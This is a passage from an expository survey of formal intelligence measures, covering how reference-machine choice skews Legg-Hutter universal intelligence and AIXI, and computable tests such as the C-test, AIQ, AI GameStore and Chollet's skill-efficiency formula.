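Those 5 bits have a large effect because they apply in opposite directions. The swap divides the maze's weight by 32 and multiplies the card game's by 32, so the ratio between them changes by a factor of 1,024. To stay ahead after the swap, A would need a weighted lead in the maze on U more than 1,024 times its weighted deficit in the card game, but its lead is only 32 times as large.

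Interpreters for real programming languages are usually much longer than 5 bits, while nearly all the weight in the measure lies on environments with fairly short programs. A constant that size is negligible for a billion-bit object, but it can reorder all the environments that carry most of the weight. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents, and later work showed how large these changes can be.

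### Rigged machines

One can easily build a universal machine that favours a particular object. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes a string of a million coin tosses, which a randomly chosen program on an ordinary machine prints with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. He then defines a new machine that prints the string when the program is the single bit 0. If a program starts with 1, the new machine removes the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The new machine is still universal, and ordinary programs are only one bit longer on it, but a randomly chosen program now prints the string with a probability of more than one half.

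Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, applies the same trick to universal intelligence. On his reference machine, a single bit produces one chosen environment, giving it a weight of 1/2, and every other environment's program has to start with a long row of zeros. With 21 zeros, all the other environments have a combined weight of less than a millionth. If the chosen environment is chess, a computer that always wins and can do nothing else scores about 0.5, which is almost the highest score possible on that machine. On an ordinary reference machine, the same computer would score close to zero.

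Leike and Hutter generalised such constructions in 2015. Their version of the measure discounts later rewards instead of capping the total reward, and their agents are deterministic. They start from any valid set of weights, shrink all of them by the same factor, and give the freed weight to one environment of their choice, which produces another valid set of weights.

Suppose the agent in that favoured environment must first open a red door or a blue door. The red door leads to "heaven", where the reward is 1 in every round forever, and the blue door leads to "hell", where the reward is always 0. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, every agent that opens the red door scores above 0.999 and every agent that opens the blue door scores below 0.001, so an agent's first action almost entirely determines its score.

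Changing the reference machine can give AIXI a score close to 0. Suppose an environment has two doors, one leading to hell, where the agent gets no reward, and the other to maximum reward. Nobody can compute which door an AIXI built for some other machine would open, but it must open one, and one version of the environment has hell behind that door. On a machine that gives that version nearly all the weight, this AIXI scores close to 0, while an agent that opens the other door scores close to 1. AIXI is guaranteed to have the highest universal intelligence only on the machine it was built for.

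#### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter also do the reverse, keeping the measure fixed and rebuilding AIXI on a rigged machine. They take any policy that a program can carry out, such as "do nothing", and define an environment that behaves exactly as AIXI would ordinarily expect while the agent follows that policy. Once the agent deviates, the environment never gives reward again.

Suppose the environment in which deviating from doing nothing leads to hell (zero reward forever) has 100 times the weight of all other environments together. AIXI then assigns 99% probability to this environment, so its expected reward from deviating is at most about 0.0099. Whenever the expected reward from doing nothing is above 0.01, AIXI does nothing. It never gets evidence against this false hypothesis, because the ordinary hypotheses predict the same observations for an agent that does nothing. Leike and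 Hutter call such a prior dogmatic.

The same construction can keep AIXI on one slot machine forever, as long as that machine pays something on average. It can also make AIXI predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. An AIXI that maximized only its next reward would avoid the second failure, because the threat of losing later rewards would not affect it.

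Some computable policies score close to the minimum on an ordinary machine. An AIXI that is dogmatic about such a policy copies it for as long as the rewards matter, so it also scores close to the minimum, a result Leike and Hutter call "Some AIXIs are Stupid".

The dogmatic weights can also define the intelligence measure. The AIXI built for those weights then has the highest score by definition. With a small enough threshold, it behaves like the chosen policy for as long as the rewards matter, so that policy scores almost as high. On a suitable machine, doing nothing is therefore close to the most intelligent behaviour possible. It ranks this high because the weights make nearly everything else fail, so the top score may itself be low.

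#### Results that hold on every machine

Pareto optimality is a way to judge agents without weighting environments. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Mathematicians had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter show that every agent is, if the set of environments includes all computable ones. For any agent and any rival that behaves differently, some environment leads both to the point where their actions first differ, then rewards the first agent's action forever and gives the rival nothing. So no rival can do at least as well in every environment.

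According to Dominitz and Manski, decision theorists agree on only one rule, which is to discard an option if another does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. Across all computable environments, no agent is worse than another in this way, so the rule discards no agent.

Leike and Hutter also prove that for any agent, including AIXI, some lookup table scores almost the same. The table lists the agent's action for every possible history of the first k rounds, and afterwards always gives the same action. With a discount rate of 0.95 per round, rounds after the 100th carry about 0.6% of the total weight, so a table for 100 rounds comes within 0.006 of AIXI's score. If the environment can respond in four ways each round, the table needs more than 10⁵⁹ entries. Nobody could compute the right entries for AIXI, but a correct table exists. A high score therefore doesn't prove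 that an agent learns, though any real agent that fits into a computer would need a more compact method.

If researchers keep only the results that hold for every universal machine, they can say little about which agent is more intelligent. Similarly, *Intelligence via ultrafilters* expects the measure's structural properties either to depend on specific choices in the definition or to be so general that they are weak.

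A different standard, which does not depend on the reference machine, requires that an agent's average shortfall from the best it could still achieve shrink to zero over time in every computable environment. AIXI does not meet this standard, but BayesExp, which adds exploration, does. BayesExp has to try actions that it knows are very likely to be damaging or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by falling into a trap it can't escape, because the best it can still achieve there may be almost nothing. Leike and Hutter doubt this is a good criterion and leave open what a better one would be.

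### Uniform weights favour nobody

Giving all environments equal weight would avoid the choice of reference machine, but this is possible only for a finite set of environments. Hibbard worked out the consequences for a finite set in which each environment is a machine that has a fixed number of internal states and never returns to a state it has left.

Under these conditions every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. Suppose the possible rewards are 0 and 1. Each environment that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state can be paired with one that gives 0 there and is otherwise identical. The agent visits that state at most once, so it cannot use earlier observations to work out which of the two environments it is in. Across all the pairs, every agent averages 0.5, whether it plans carefully or acts at random.

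This is a version of the no-free-lunch theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready proved for optimisation algorithms, as *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (2019) recounts. The theorem seems to rule out above-average performance on unknown problems, so *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers whether it also rules out any formal definition of intelligence. The paper answers that intelligence is an advantage only in worlds with regularities.

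That answer is reasonable, but it means a useful measure has to favour some regularities over others, and choosing a universal machine does not guarantee this. Hibbard noted that if the measure summed over programs instead of distinct behaviours, someone could build a machine on which all agents score nearly the same. Leike and Hutter later built such a machine for agents with a fixed lifetime of m rounds, using a version of the measure that does sum over programs. Each program on their machine begins with m extra bits, and each bit determines whether the machine reverses the agent's action in that round. All patterns of reversal have equal weight, so the agent's choices make no difference on average. Other reference machines can favour almost any agent.

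### Can anyone pick the right machine?

The rigged machines look contrived, since the one that makes all agents equal has no programs of m bits or fewer and the dogmatic one has a policy built into it. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine, for example by capping the number of states and symbols it uses. They expected that switching between simple machines would have only a minor effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents. They also thought that the ranking of very basic agents, such as the random agent and the table-keeper, would not depend much on which natural machine was chosen.

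They did not prove this. It is false for machines in general, since even AIXI's score can fall close to zero, but it may be true of simple ones. On a simple machine, the environment with heaven behind the red door and the one with heaven behind the blue door should have programs of about the same length, so their effects on the scores would nearly cancel out. A large lead, like AIXI's over an agent that acts at random, would probably survive a change of simple machine. A small lead might not, because a one-bit difference in length between the two programs gives one environment twice the weight of the other.

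Müller tried to identify natural machines without relying on taste. The machine that favours the million coin tosses can imitate the ordinary machine with one extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to do the reverse. Perhaps unnatural machines are always hard to imitate. Müller imagined feeding random bits to a universal machine until it imitates another, then feeding random bits to that one, and so on. If the process settled into stable proportions, the machines it visited most often would count as the natural ones.

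The process in which machines randomly imitate one another does not settle into stable probabilities. Müller constructs an endless chain of machines in which each imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the process can go down the chain and never come back. Another proof uses a computable rule that renames all the outputs. Renaming leaves the pattern of which machine imitates which unchanged, so a method based on that pattern would have to give a string the same probability as every string it could be renamed to. There are infinitely many such strings, so each would have a probability of zero.

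Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, because each will face this ambiguity about names. Some restricted sets of machines settle into stable proportions, but renaming turns each such set into another that works equally well. This argument rules out a unique choice based on mathematics alone, but people might still agree on a choice for other reasons, such as what the world is like.

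Another proposal is to accept a machine only if short interpreters translate between it and an agreed reference machine in both directions. This excludes Müller's rigged machine, since one of the interpreters would need a million bits. Leike and Hutter object that the proposal just moves the problem to the choice of the agreed machine. The test could also admit a dogmatic machine that keeps AIXI idle whenever it expects doing nothing to yield more than 0.01. By Leike and Hutter's figures, ordinary programs need only about 7 extra bits on such a machine. The interpreter in the other direction has to describe only the policy and the threshold, plus a fixed overhead, and "do nothing" has a very short description. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) addresses the problem more directly by suggesting that a class of machines suited to learning must not allow arbitrary weights. Natural machines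 must meet this condition, but it is not enough to identify them.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one minimal machine as a "Schelling point", an option people would settle on because it is the obvious choice. They could still write programs in their favourite languages by using interpreters. The paper argues that the exact choice then matters little, since the hidden constants in its results stay small. This is a good answer for theorems about learning. Agreeing on a machine would also make agents' scores comparable, but another equally minimal machine might still rank the agents differently.

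Hibbard prefers an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, and sets minimum and maximum program lengths so that no single environment dominates. People describe the physical world largely with numbers, so short programs in such a language should produce environments that resemble that world. This reason for the weights comes from knowledge of our world, not from the theory of computation. Google DeepMind's later suggestion to favour tasks of human interest also relies on such knowledge.

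Dominitz and Manski would object to using any of these machines to judge which environments are likely. They call "simplicity" a vague word that people interpret very differently, and they suspect that superintelligent machines might disagree about it too. The choice of reference machine is an exact version of this problem, because each reference machine defines simplicity differently. They also quote the economist Milton Friedman, who admitted that choosing among hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well is partly arbitrary, but they criticise him for not considering that scientists could make predictions under the whole range of plausible hypotheses.

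A researcher could do the same for intelligence scores by calculating them on several plausible reference machines and reporting only the comparisons that hold on all of them. Some pairs of agents would be left unranked, but the remaining comparisons would not depend on one disputed choice of machine.

### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026) makes a similar argument in *The Relativity of AGI* without using reference machines. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by nine conditions, including breadth, transfer from one task to another and robustness. Each condition is relative to a set of tasks, a probability for each task, a way of scoring and a budget of resources. Majumdar argues that the claim that a system is "AGI" is undefined unless these are specified.

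The proof that the same system can qualify as intelligent under one distribution of tasks and fail under another uses one distribution containing only a task the system does well and another containing only a task it does badly. This proves that the choice of distribution matters, but a single task is hardly a test of generality. The proof therefore shows little about how much a verdict would change between two broad and sensible distributions.

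Majumdar also argues that generality is fragile. Suppose a system counts as broad if it fails at most 5% of tasks, weighted by probability. If it fails any task, someone can make that task more common until the failures exceed 5%. Majumdar writes that arbitrarily small shifts are enough, but the paper's theorem requires a shift larger than the permitted failure rate. The label's fragility depends on how close the system is to the threshold. A system that fails none of the likely tasks still counts as broad after any shift of up to 5%, while one that fails 4% can lose the label after a shift of just over 1%.

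Another of Majumdar's theorems covers a system that must do well on average under every distribution over tasks. The hardest distribution puts all its weight on the system's worst task, so the guaranteed average equals the worst score. An evaluator can report this score as a guarantee for every distribution, but adding a single adversarial task can reduce it to zero. If the task set includes the red-door environment and its twin, every deterministic agent has a worst score of zero.

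A score that depends on a distribution can still be useful. A car's average fuel consumption depends on the mix of city and motorway driving, but buyers can compare cars if the figures use the same stated mix. A car that uses less fuel in both settings uses less on every mix. Similarly, if one AI system beats another on every task in a finite set, it has the higher weighted average for any choice of positive weights. Leike and Hutter's result that no agent is better overall depends on including hostile environments that researchers would rarely put in a practical test.

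### One scale or several

All these arguments assume that results in different environments can be put on one scale, even if people disagree about the weights. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a philosophical dispute over this assumption. Realists think that intelligence is a single capacity measurable in any system, while pluralists think that it consists of several capacities, each tied to a context, which no common measure can rank. Universal intelligence is a realist definition because its weighted sum assumes that the environments are comparable.

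Their example is the desert ant, which finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. This works well in a featureless landscape, but in a forest an animal that navigates by landmarks would do much better. Suppose the ant's method scores 0.9 in the desert and 0.1 in the forest, while the landmark method scores 0.3 and 0.8 (invented figures). The ant's method has the higher weighted average only if the desert gets more than about 54% of the weight. A realist needs a reason for choosing a particular weight, while a pluralist would report the two scores separately.

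Realists can reply that the two animals use different methods to solve the same problem, which is finding a path under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that "path-finding" is a category that human observers impose on two different activities. Oldenburg and colleagues point out a problem with the pluralist answer. If each system can be judged only in its own context, every species that has survived counts as intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

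Leike and Hutter's theorems do not settle this dispute. They show that the definition leaves the weights open, but there could still be a single capacity that some set of weights would capture. Pluralists make the stronger claim that no set of weights would be right. Someone can also combine parts of both positions, for example by believing that intelligence is one underlying process but testing it domain by domain because no satisfactory universal measure exists yet.

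## Computable tests built from the formal definition

Universal intelligence sums an agent's rewards over infinitely many environments, lets each environment run forever, and weights each one by its Kolmogorov complexity, which no procedure can compute in general. A test of a real system has to use a finite number of environments, stop each one at some point, and substitute something computable for Kolmogorov complexity. Researchers have done this in several ways since 1998, each of which brought back some of the human choices that Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid.

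### Letter series graded by computation

One of these tests, the C-test, is older than the definition. Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado published it in 1998. Test-takers continue series of letters, as in many IQ tests. In one example from *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010), the series a, d, g, j continues with m, since each letter comes three places after the one before. In another, a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g, since the series alternates between letters that go backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and letters that go forwards in steps of two (a, c, e, g). On the C-test's scale, the first series has a complexity of 9 and the second 12.

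Designers of IQ tests usually learn how hard a question is by trying it out on people. In the C-test the difficulty comes from the series alone. Hernández-Orallo used a variant of Kolmogorov complexity, devised by Leonid Levin, that also counts running time:

$$Kt(x)=\min_{p\,:\,U(p)=x}\{\ell(p)+\log_2 t(p)\}$$

Here ℓ(p) is the length in bits of a program p that prints x on the reference machine U, and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. For a 10-bit program, ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p) is 13 if it finishes in 8 steps and about 30 if it takes a million.

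Counting running time makes the measure computable. To find out whether a series has a complexity of 20 or less, one only has to run each program of up to 20 bits for a limited time (32 steps for a 15-bit program), so the search ends even if some of the programs would otherwise run forever. The search still takes a lot of computation. According to Legg and Joel Veness, working out the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test took more than two trillion program runs.

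Any series of letters can be continued in many ways, so Hernández-Orallo kept only series for which no other rule of similar complexity fitted all the letters. This also makes the test less dependent on the reference machine, because a small change in program lengths is less likely to make a different rule the simplest.

People's scores on the C-test correlated strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. This is good evidence that the computed complexity is related to what makes such puzzles hard for humans, but it doesn't make the C-test a suitable test for machines. Sanghi and Dowe's small program did well on IQ tests, which persuaded Hernández-Orallo and Dowe that the C-test covers at most part of intelligence. The C-test also leaves out exploration and most planning, because the test-taker never acts on anything.

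The C-test adds up results over a range of complexities without giving the simplest puzzles nearly all the weight. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) extends this to interactive tasks by grading each one by the complexity of an acceptable policy for it. Legg and Hutter had considered and rejected this kind of weighting.

*SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, is a recent test of this kind that uses a "human-agnostic" metric based on compression and prediction. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* reports that versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and other language models generally failed to get past "print" solutions, which repeat the given data without finding a rule behind it. Newer versions of a model sometimes did worse than older ones. But finding short rules for short sequences is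 a narrow skill, and a poor result is weak evidence of how well the same model would pursue a goal over many steps.

### A test that adapts to its subject

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted an interactive test for any subject, from an ape to a program, that would give a score whenever the examiner stopped it. They called it an anytime test. They found several faults in the obvious approach of drawing environments at random with Legg and Hutter's weights and limiting the number of rounds.

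One problem is that the same trivial environments would come up again and again, because the 16 or so environments with a complexity of at most 4 bits would have about 95% of the weight. Another is that many environments can't be used to compare agents, such as those that give the same reward whatever the agent does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore admit only "reward-sensitive" environments, in which the agent can always still affect its rewards within a set number of moves. An agent may fall into a hole it can't leave, as long as its actions there still affect its rewards. This requirement excludes the heavens and hells that Leike and Hutter used to overturn rankings. It also excludes normal draughts, because some positions are lost whatever the player does. Draughts would qualify if losing in 45 moves scored better than losing in 25.

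Capping an environment's total reward at 1 is also a problem, because every agent's average reward per round then shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. Without the cap, if rewards stay positive, even an agent that acts at random accumulates more and more. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe let rewards range from −1 to 1 and require "balanced" environments, in which random behaviour earns zero on average. In one of their examples, a robot presses one of three buttons each round. It gains a point if the matching cell holds a white ball and loses a point if it holds a black one. The balls are distributed so that always pressing the first button earns an average of 0.5 per round, always pressing either of the others loses an average of 0.25, and pressing at random averages zero.

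The test itself is a loop:

1. Start with a complexity level of 1 and a time slot of one microsecond.
2. Pick an unused environment at about the current level and let the agent act in it until the time slot ends.
3. Record the average reward and raise or lower the level by half that reward, as a proportion of the level.
4. Make the time slot 50% longer and return to step 2.

When the examiner stops the test, the score is the average of the recorded rewards. An agent at level 8 that earns 0.5 moves up to level 10. If it then earns −0.4, it drops back to 8. The time slots grow quickly. The 35th environment lasts about a second and the 47th about two minutes, so a fast program and a slow human both soon get slots that suit them. The complexity measure includes the environment's slowest response, so that nobody has to wait hours for an observation.

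Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also had to block several ways to cheat. An agent could act at random until its average reward was positive and then stop, so the formula discards the agent's most recent rewards as idle time passes. An agent might also fail on purpose to get easier environments, but the difficulty level falls only in proportion to the agent's negative rewards, which lower its score.

Complexity is an imperfect guide for this adjustment, because a higher level doesn't guarantee a harder task. Suppose an environment is simple except after one particular sequence of 20 left or right moves. Its program is long because it has to include the complicated part, but an agent that moves at random has less than one chance in a million of reaching that part.

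The final average is also questionable. If an agent reached a level it could not get beyond, its later gains and losses would roughly cancel out, so a weak agent stuck at level 5 and a strong one stuck at level 50 could end up with similar averages. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect capable agents to keep earning positive rewards, since large environments contain many simple patterns to exploit. If they are wrong, the level an agent reaches would be more informative than its score.

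### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula in 2011. Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, estimates universal intelligence by sampling. They generate a program from random bits, run it as an environment, let the agent interact with it for a fixed number of rounds and record the reward. In its simplest form, the estimate is the plain average over N such programs:

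$$\mathrm{AIQ}(\pi)=\frac{R_1+R_2+\cdots+R_N}{N}$$

Here R₁ is the reward that agent π collected in one run with the first program, R₂ the reward with the second, and so on.

The formula no longer includes the weight of 2 to the power of minus the length because the sampling already applies it, and multiplying by it again would count it twice. Random bits produce a particular 5-bit program once in 32 attempts on average and a particular 10-bit program once in 1,024. In the earlier example of the invented agents A and B, the three environments have programs of 5, 10 and 15 bits. In 32,768 draws, these programs turn up about 1,024 times, 32 times and once. A collects 1,024 × 0.6 + 32 × 0.2, or about 621, and B collects 1,024 × 0.5 + 32 + 1, or 545. Dividing by 32,768 gives 0.0189 and 0.0166, the same scores as the weighted sum.

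Sampling also removes the need to know an environment's Kolmogorov complexity, but it changes the weights slightly because every program that produces an environment counts, not only the shortest. If a 5-bit program and two 7-bit programs all produce the same environment, its weight is 1/32 + 2/128, or 3/64.

Legg and Veness chose BF as the reference machine. BF is a programming language with eight instructions for moving along a tape, changing the numbers on it, reading, writing and looping. Every string of these symbols was easy to turn into a program. They added an instruction that writes a random symbol, and put the agent's past actions on the input tape so that environments could respond to them. They removed pointless code and discarded programs that never read or wrote anything. To avoid waiting for programs that never finish, they discarded any that needed more than 1,000 steps in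 a round. About 90% of programs stayed within the limit. One extra random bit decided whether to reverse all the rewards, so an agent acting at random would score zero.

They tested six kinds of agent, with 10,000 sampled programs per test for all but the slowest, MC-AIXI. In runs of 100,000 rounds, the agents came out in this order, from lowest to highest:

- Random, which scored zero as intended.
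- Freq, which mostly repeats the action with the best average reward and ignores what it observes.
- Q(0), a basic form of Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation.
- Q(λ), which also passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions.
- HLQ(λ), a version that adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

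This is the order they expected. In shorter runs, the other agents stayed in the same order but MC-AIXI ranked lower, because its complex model takes a long time to learn. The choice of run length therefore affected which agent came first. The results were similar when the tapes used 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5, and when the reward and the observation were swapped. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations consistently raised its score.

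The sample was less dominated by trivial environments than one might expect from the formula. Almost 40% of the programs had 10 symbols or fewer, but a substantial share had 20 or more, and Legg and Veness could not make sense of many environments with programs of about 30 symbols. Their software sorted programs into groups and sampled more heavily from those whose results varied most, to get more precise estimates for the same effort. It then multiplied each group's average by the group's known probability, so the calculation again used some explicit weights.

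The experiment shows that an approximation of universal intelligence can rank simple learning programs sensibly. But Legg and Veness judged the ranking by whether it matched their expectations, so the test offers little guidance when people disagree about which agent is more intelligent. They had also tried only one reference machine and its close variants, though they were somewhat reassured that the first one they tried worked.

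### Twenty people and a learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave the same exercises to humans and to Q-learning, using a simplified prototype of the anytime test that did not adapt to the subject. Among other things, they wanted to know whether the scores would reflect the real difference in intelligence between the two, so scores that contradicted expectations counted against the test.

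Each exercise took place in a set of three to nine connected cells. Two characters called Good and Evil moved between the cells in a fixed, repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards behind and Evil left negative ones. The player could see every cell but did not know at first which character was which. A player who worked out Good's route could follow it and collect the rewards. The seven exercises had 20 to 80 moves each and 350 in total. At about four seconds per move, a person takes a little over 20 minutes to complete them.

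The 20 human players were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department. They saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull for Evil would have revealed the answer. Q-learning received the same information as data. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had tuned its two main settings by trying 400 combinations, each for 1,000 sessions, on environments of the same general type.

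| | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Correlation between complexity and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.237 | 0.150 | −0.257 |
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 | −0.444 |

Random play would average zero, and the highest possible reward is 1. Q-learning scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.506). Both did worse in more complex environments, as the theory predicts. The estimate of complexity was based on how far a standard compression program could shrink the pattern of moves.

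A sample of 20 people is too small to show that the two are equal even at this game. More fundamentally, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was probably not general enough. They thought the universal distribution was a likely cause because it favours very simple patterns and leaves almost no room for rich interaction. Good and Evil never reacted to the player, and little that a person learned in one exercise was useful in the next. In their view, a better distribution would include more environments that reward building on earlier knowledge and dealing with others. The anYnt project's *Anytime Universal Intelligence* lists one proposal, the "Darwin-Wallace distribution", which its designers describe as more realistic.

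Legg and Veness also blamed the test, suspecting that its environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, kept the idea of one test for every kind of subject but wrote that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly".

Rejecting the test because it scored humans close to Q-learning is reasonable, just as it would be reasonable to reject a thermometer that gave the same reading in ice and in boiling water. But we already know that boiling water is hotter, whereas the formal definition was supposed to provide a way to determine which agents are more intelligent. Legg and Hutter had themselves suggested that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. If they were right, a faithful test of universal intelligence could also put humans close to Q-learning,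 and the definition would then differ from what most people mean by intelligence.

### From all environments to games

In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) proposed a test restricted to games. They acknowledged that leaving out environments introduces a bias and makes a benchmark less general, but games have clear rules and scores, run quickly on computers, and interest many people. They planned to sample games written in a game description language, with shorter and faster games more likely to appear. The design of that language would determine which games have short descriptions, much as the choice of BF determined which environments were common in AIQ.

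They also changed how learning is scored. Averaging the scores from all attempts penalises an agent for exploring, but rewarding improvement would encourage agents to play badly on purpose at first. In their design, an agent has a total time budget and chooses how long to practise before switching irreversibly to an evaluation phase, which is the only part that counts. An agent that plans well without practice can switch at once, while one that learns by trial and error can spend most of its time practising.

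*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further by using games that people already play. It defines an ideal set of tasks, the "Multiverse of Human Games", as all the games people could invent and enjoy, weighted by how likely people are to create and spread them. It contrasts this with universal distributions, which put most of their weight on games that nobody would build or want to play. ARC-AGI-3 also uses games, to test learning.

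Ying and colleagues drew a first sample from 7,500 entries in Apple's App Store charts across 15 countries, along with popular independent games from the Steam store. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then selected games that a person could play within a few minutes, score numerically and learn without much special knowledge, which ruled out poker. That left 100 games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a simplified version of each, and human testers requested corrections until it played well. A new game takes about half an hour to make, so the supply can keep growing as models improve. To limit how much models train on the test, they publish only 10% of the games.

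One hundred and six people each played ten of the games, for two minutes per game. Seven models played all 100 games three times: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen-3-VL-32B. The game paused after every second of play so that the model could look at recent screenshots, update its notes and choose its next moves. The best model averaged 8.5 on a scale where the median human score in each game was 100. The top six models' scores were too close to separate statistically.

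The average combines two very different kinds of result. On 30–40% of the games, the models scored less than 1% of the human median. On most of the others they reached 10–30% of it, and they beat the median in a few easy games where acting quickly was enough. They did worst on games that depend on memory, planning or working out unfamiliar rules. Slow reactions probably explain little of the gap, since the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games. However, the human players probably benefited from years of experience with similar games. The models also date from 2025, and GPT-6 Astra's later results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that newer ones would do better.

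The 8.5 figure also depends on how Ying and colleagues calculated the average. They raised every score below 1 to 1 and took the geometric mean, which gives low scores a lot of influence. Suppose a model's scores are raised to 1 on 35 games and are 30 on the other 65. Its geometric mean is about 9, but its ordinary average is about 20. If the 35 low scores were raised only to 0.1, the geometric mean would be about 4.

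Hernández-Orallo co-authored the paper. The C-test was meant to measure intelligence without using humans as the reference, whereas AI GameStore selects tasks according to people's tastes and uses people's scores as the unit. Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, had already observed that few people used the C-test and its successors in practice. Human games make the results easier to interpret, since a score below 100 means the typical player did better.

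The size of the gap is harder to interpret. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of a program that scored 999,990 points at Pac-Man, while the best human score was 266,330. The ratio of almost 4 is meaningless because game points, like Arena ratings, have no natural zero. Ratios below the human level have the same problem. A model that scores 10 points where the median player scores 100 is at 10% of the human level, but if the game gave every player 1,000 points for starting, the same play would put the model at 92%.

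## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

The people who beat the models at AI GameStore's games had probably played similar games for years. A developer could close the gap by training a model on thousands of such games, but the higher score would not show that the model had become better at learning. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that every test of skill has this weakness, and instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills.

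### How developers can buy skill

A person who plays chess well must have learned to, using abilities that also help with other tasks. A machine's developers can instead build in the knowledge, as IBM's programmers did with Deep Blue, or train the machine on so much data that few situations in the test are new to it.

Chollet imagines a program that plays video games using a table of game situations, each paired with a good action. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and copies its action. With enough entries, it could master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited data. More entries would raise its skill without making it any better at handling situations unlike those in the table.

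OpenAI Five, a program that played the team battle game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Chollet suggests giving such a program new characters, or a related game, and measuring how much practice it needs. A strong human player can often use a new character well on the first attempt.

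### The formula

Chollet separates the system that learns from the programs it produces. A training algorithm, for example, produces a network that plays one game. During training, the system responds to situations and receives feedback. Learning then stops, and the finished program faces new situations. Skill is the average total score this program earns.

An evaluator sets a threshold of skill for each task. In slightly simplified notation, the system's intelligence is

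$$I=\underset{T\in\text{scope}}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_C p_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

- The scope is the set of tasks T over which the formula averages.
- θ is the skill threshold for a task.
- ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching that threshold. It also puts tasks with different scoring scales on a common footing.
- C is one possible course of training, and p is its probability. The sum includes only courses that bring the system to the threshold, so a system that gets there half the time receives half the credit.
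- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
- E stands for experience, the relevant new information the system receives during training, relative to the length of the solution.
- GD stands for generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that is still missing when one combines the untrained system with the simplest program that does perfectly in training.

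P, E and GD are measured using Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the shortest program that plays a game well enough takes 1,000 bits. If someone who has the untrained system needs 300 more bits to specify that program, P is 0.7. Experience, E, is the total amount by which new pieces of data shorten the remaining description. Irrelevant data adds nothing, and neither does repeating information the system has already learned. A slow learner has to receive the same information several times, and each time counts toward E, so E can exceed 1.

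Chollet describes generalisation difficulty, the least familiar term, as the part of the solution that the training solution explains, but his formula gives the unexplained part, and his examples fit the formula. In one example, a system sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". A very short rule that fits both is "true if greater than zero". The next point, −0.1, is "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future requires a longer program. But if the new point had been "false", the short rule would have been right. The example shows that the simplest rule can fail, but not how often.

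If the simplest program that performs perfectly in training also passes the evaluation, generalization difficulty (GD) is zero and the task adds nothing to the score, however quickly the system learned it.

### A weaker player with a higher score

In this hypothetical example, two systems learn the same game. The task has a value of 1, the threshold is winning 60% of games, and both systems always reach it.

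| | Share of games won | P | E | GD | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.1 / 1.5 = 0.04 |
| Learner | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.4 / 1.0 = 0.24 |

The specialist plays better, but the learner's intelligence score is six times as high. Chollet also gives a version of the formula that uses each system's best skill instead of a common threshold. If the other figures stay the same, this version raises the specialist's score to 0.06, still a quarter of the learner's.

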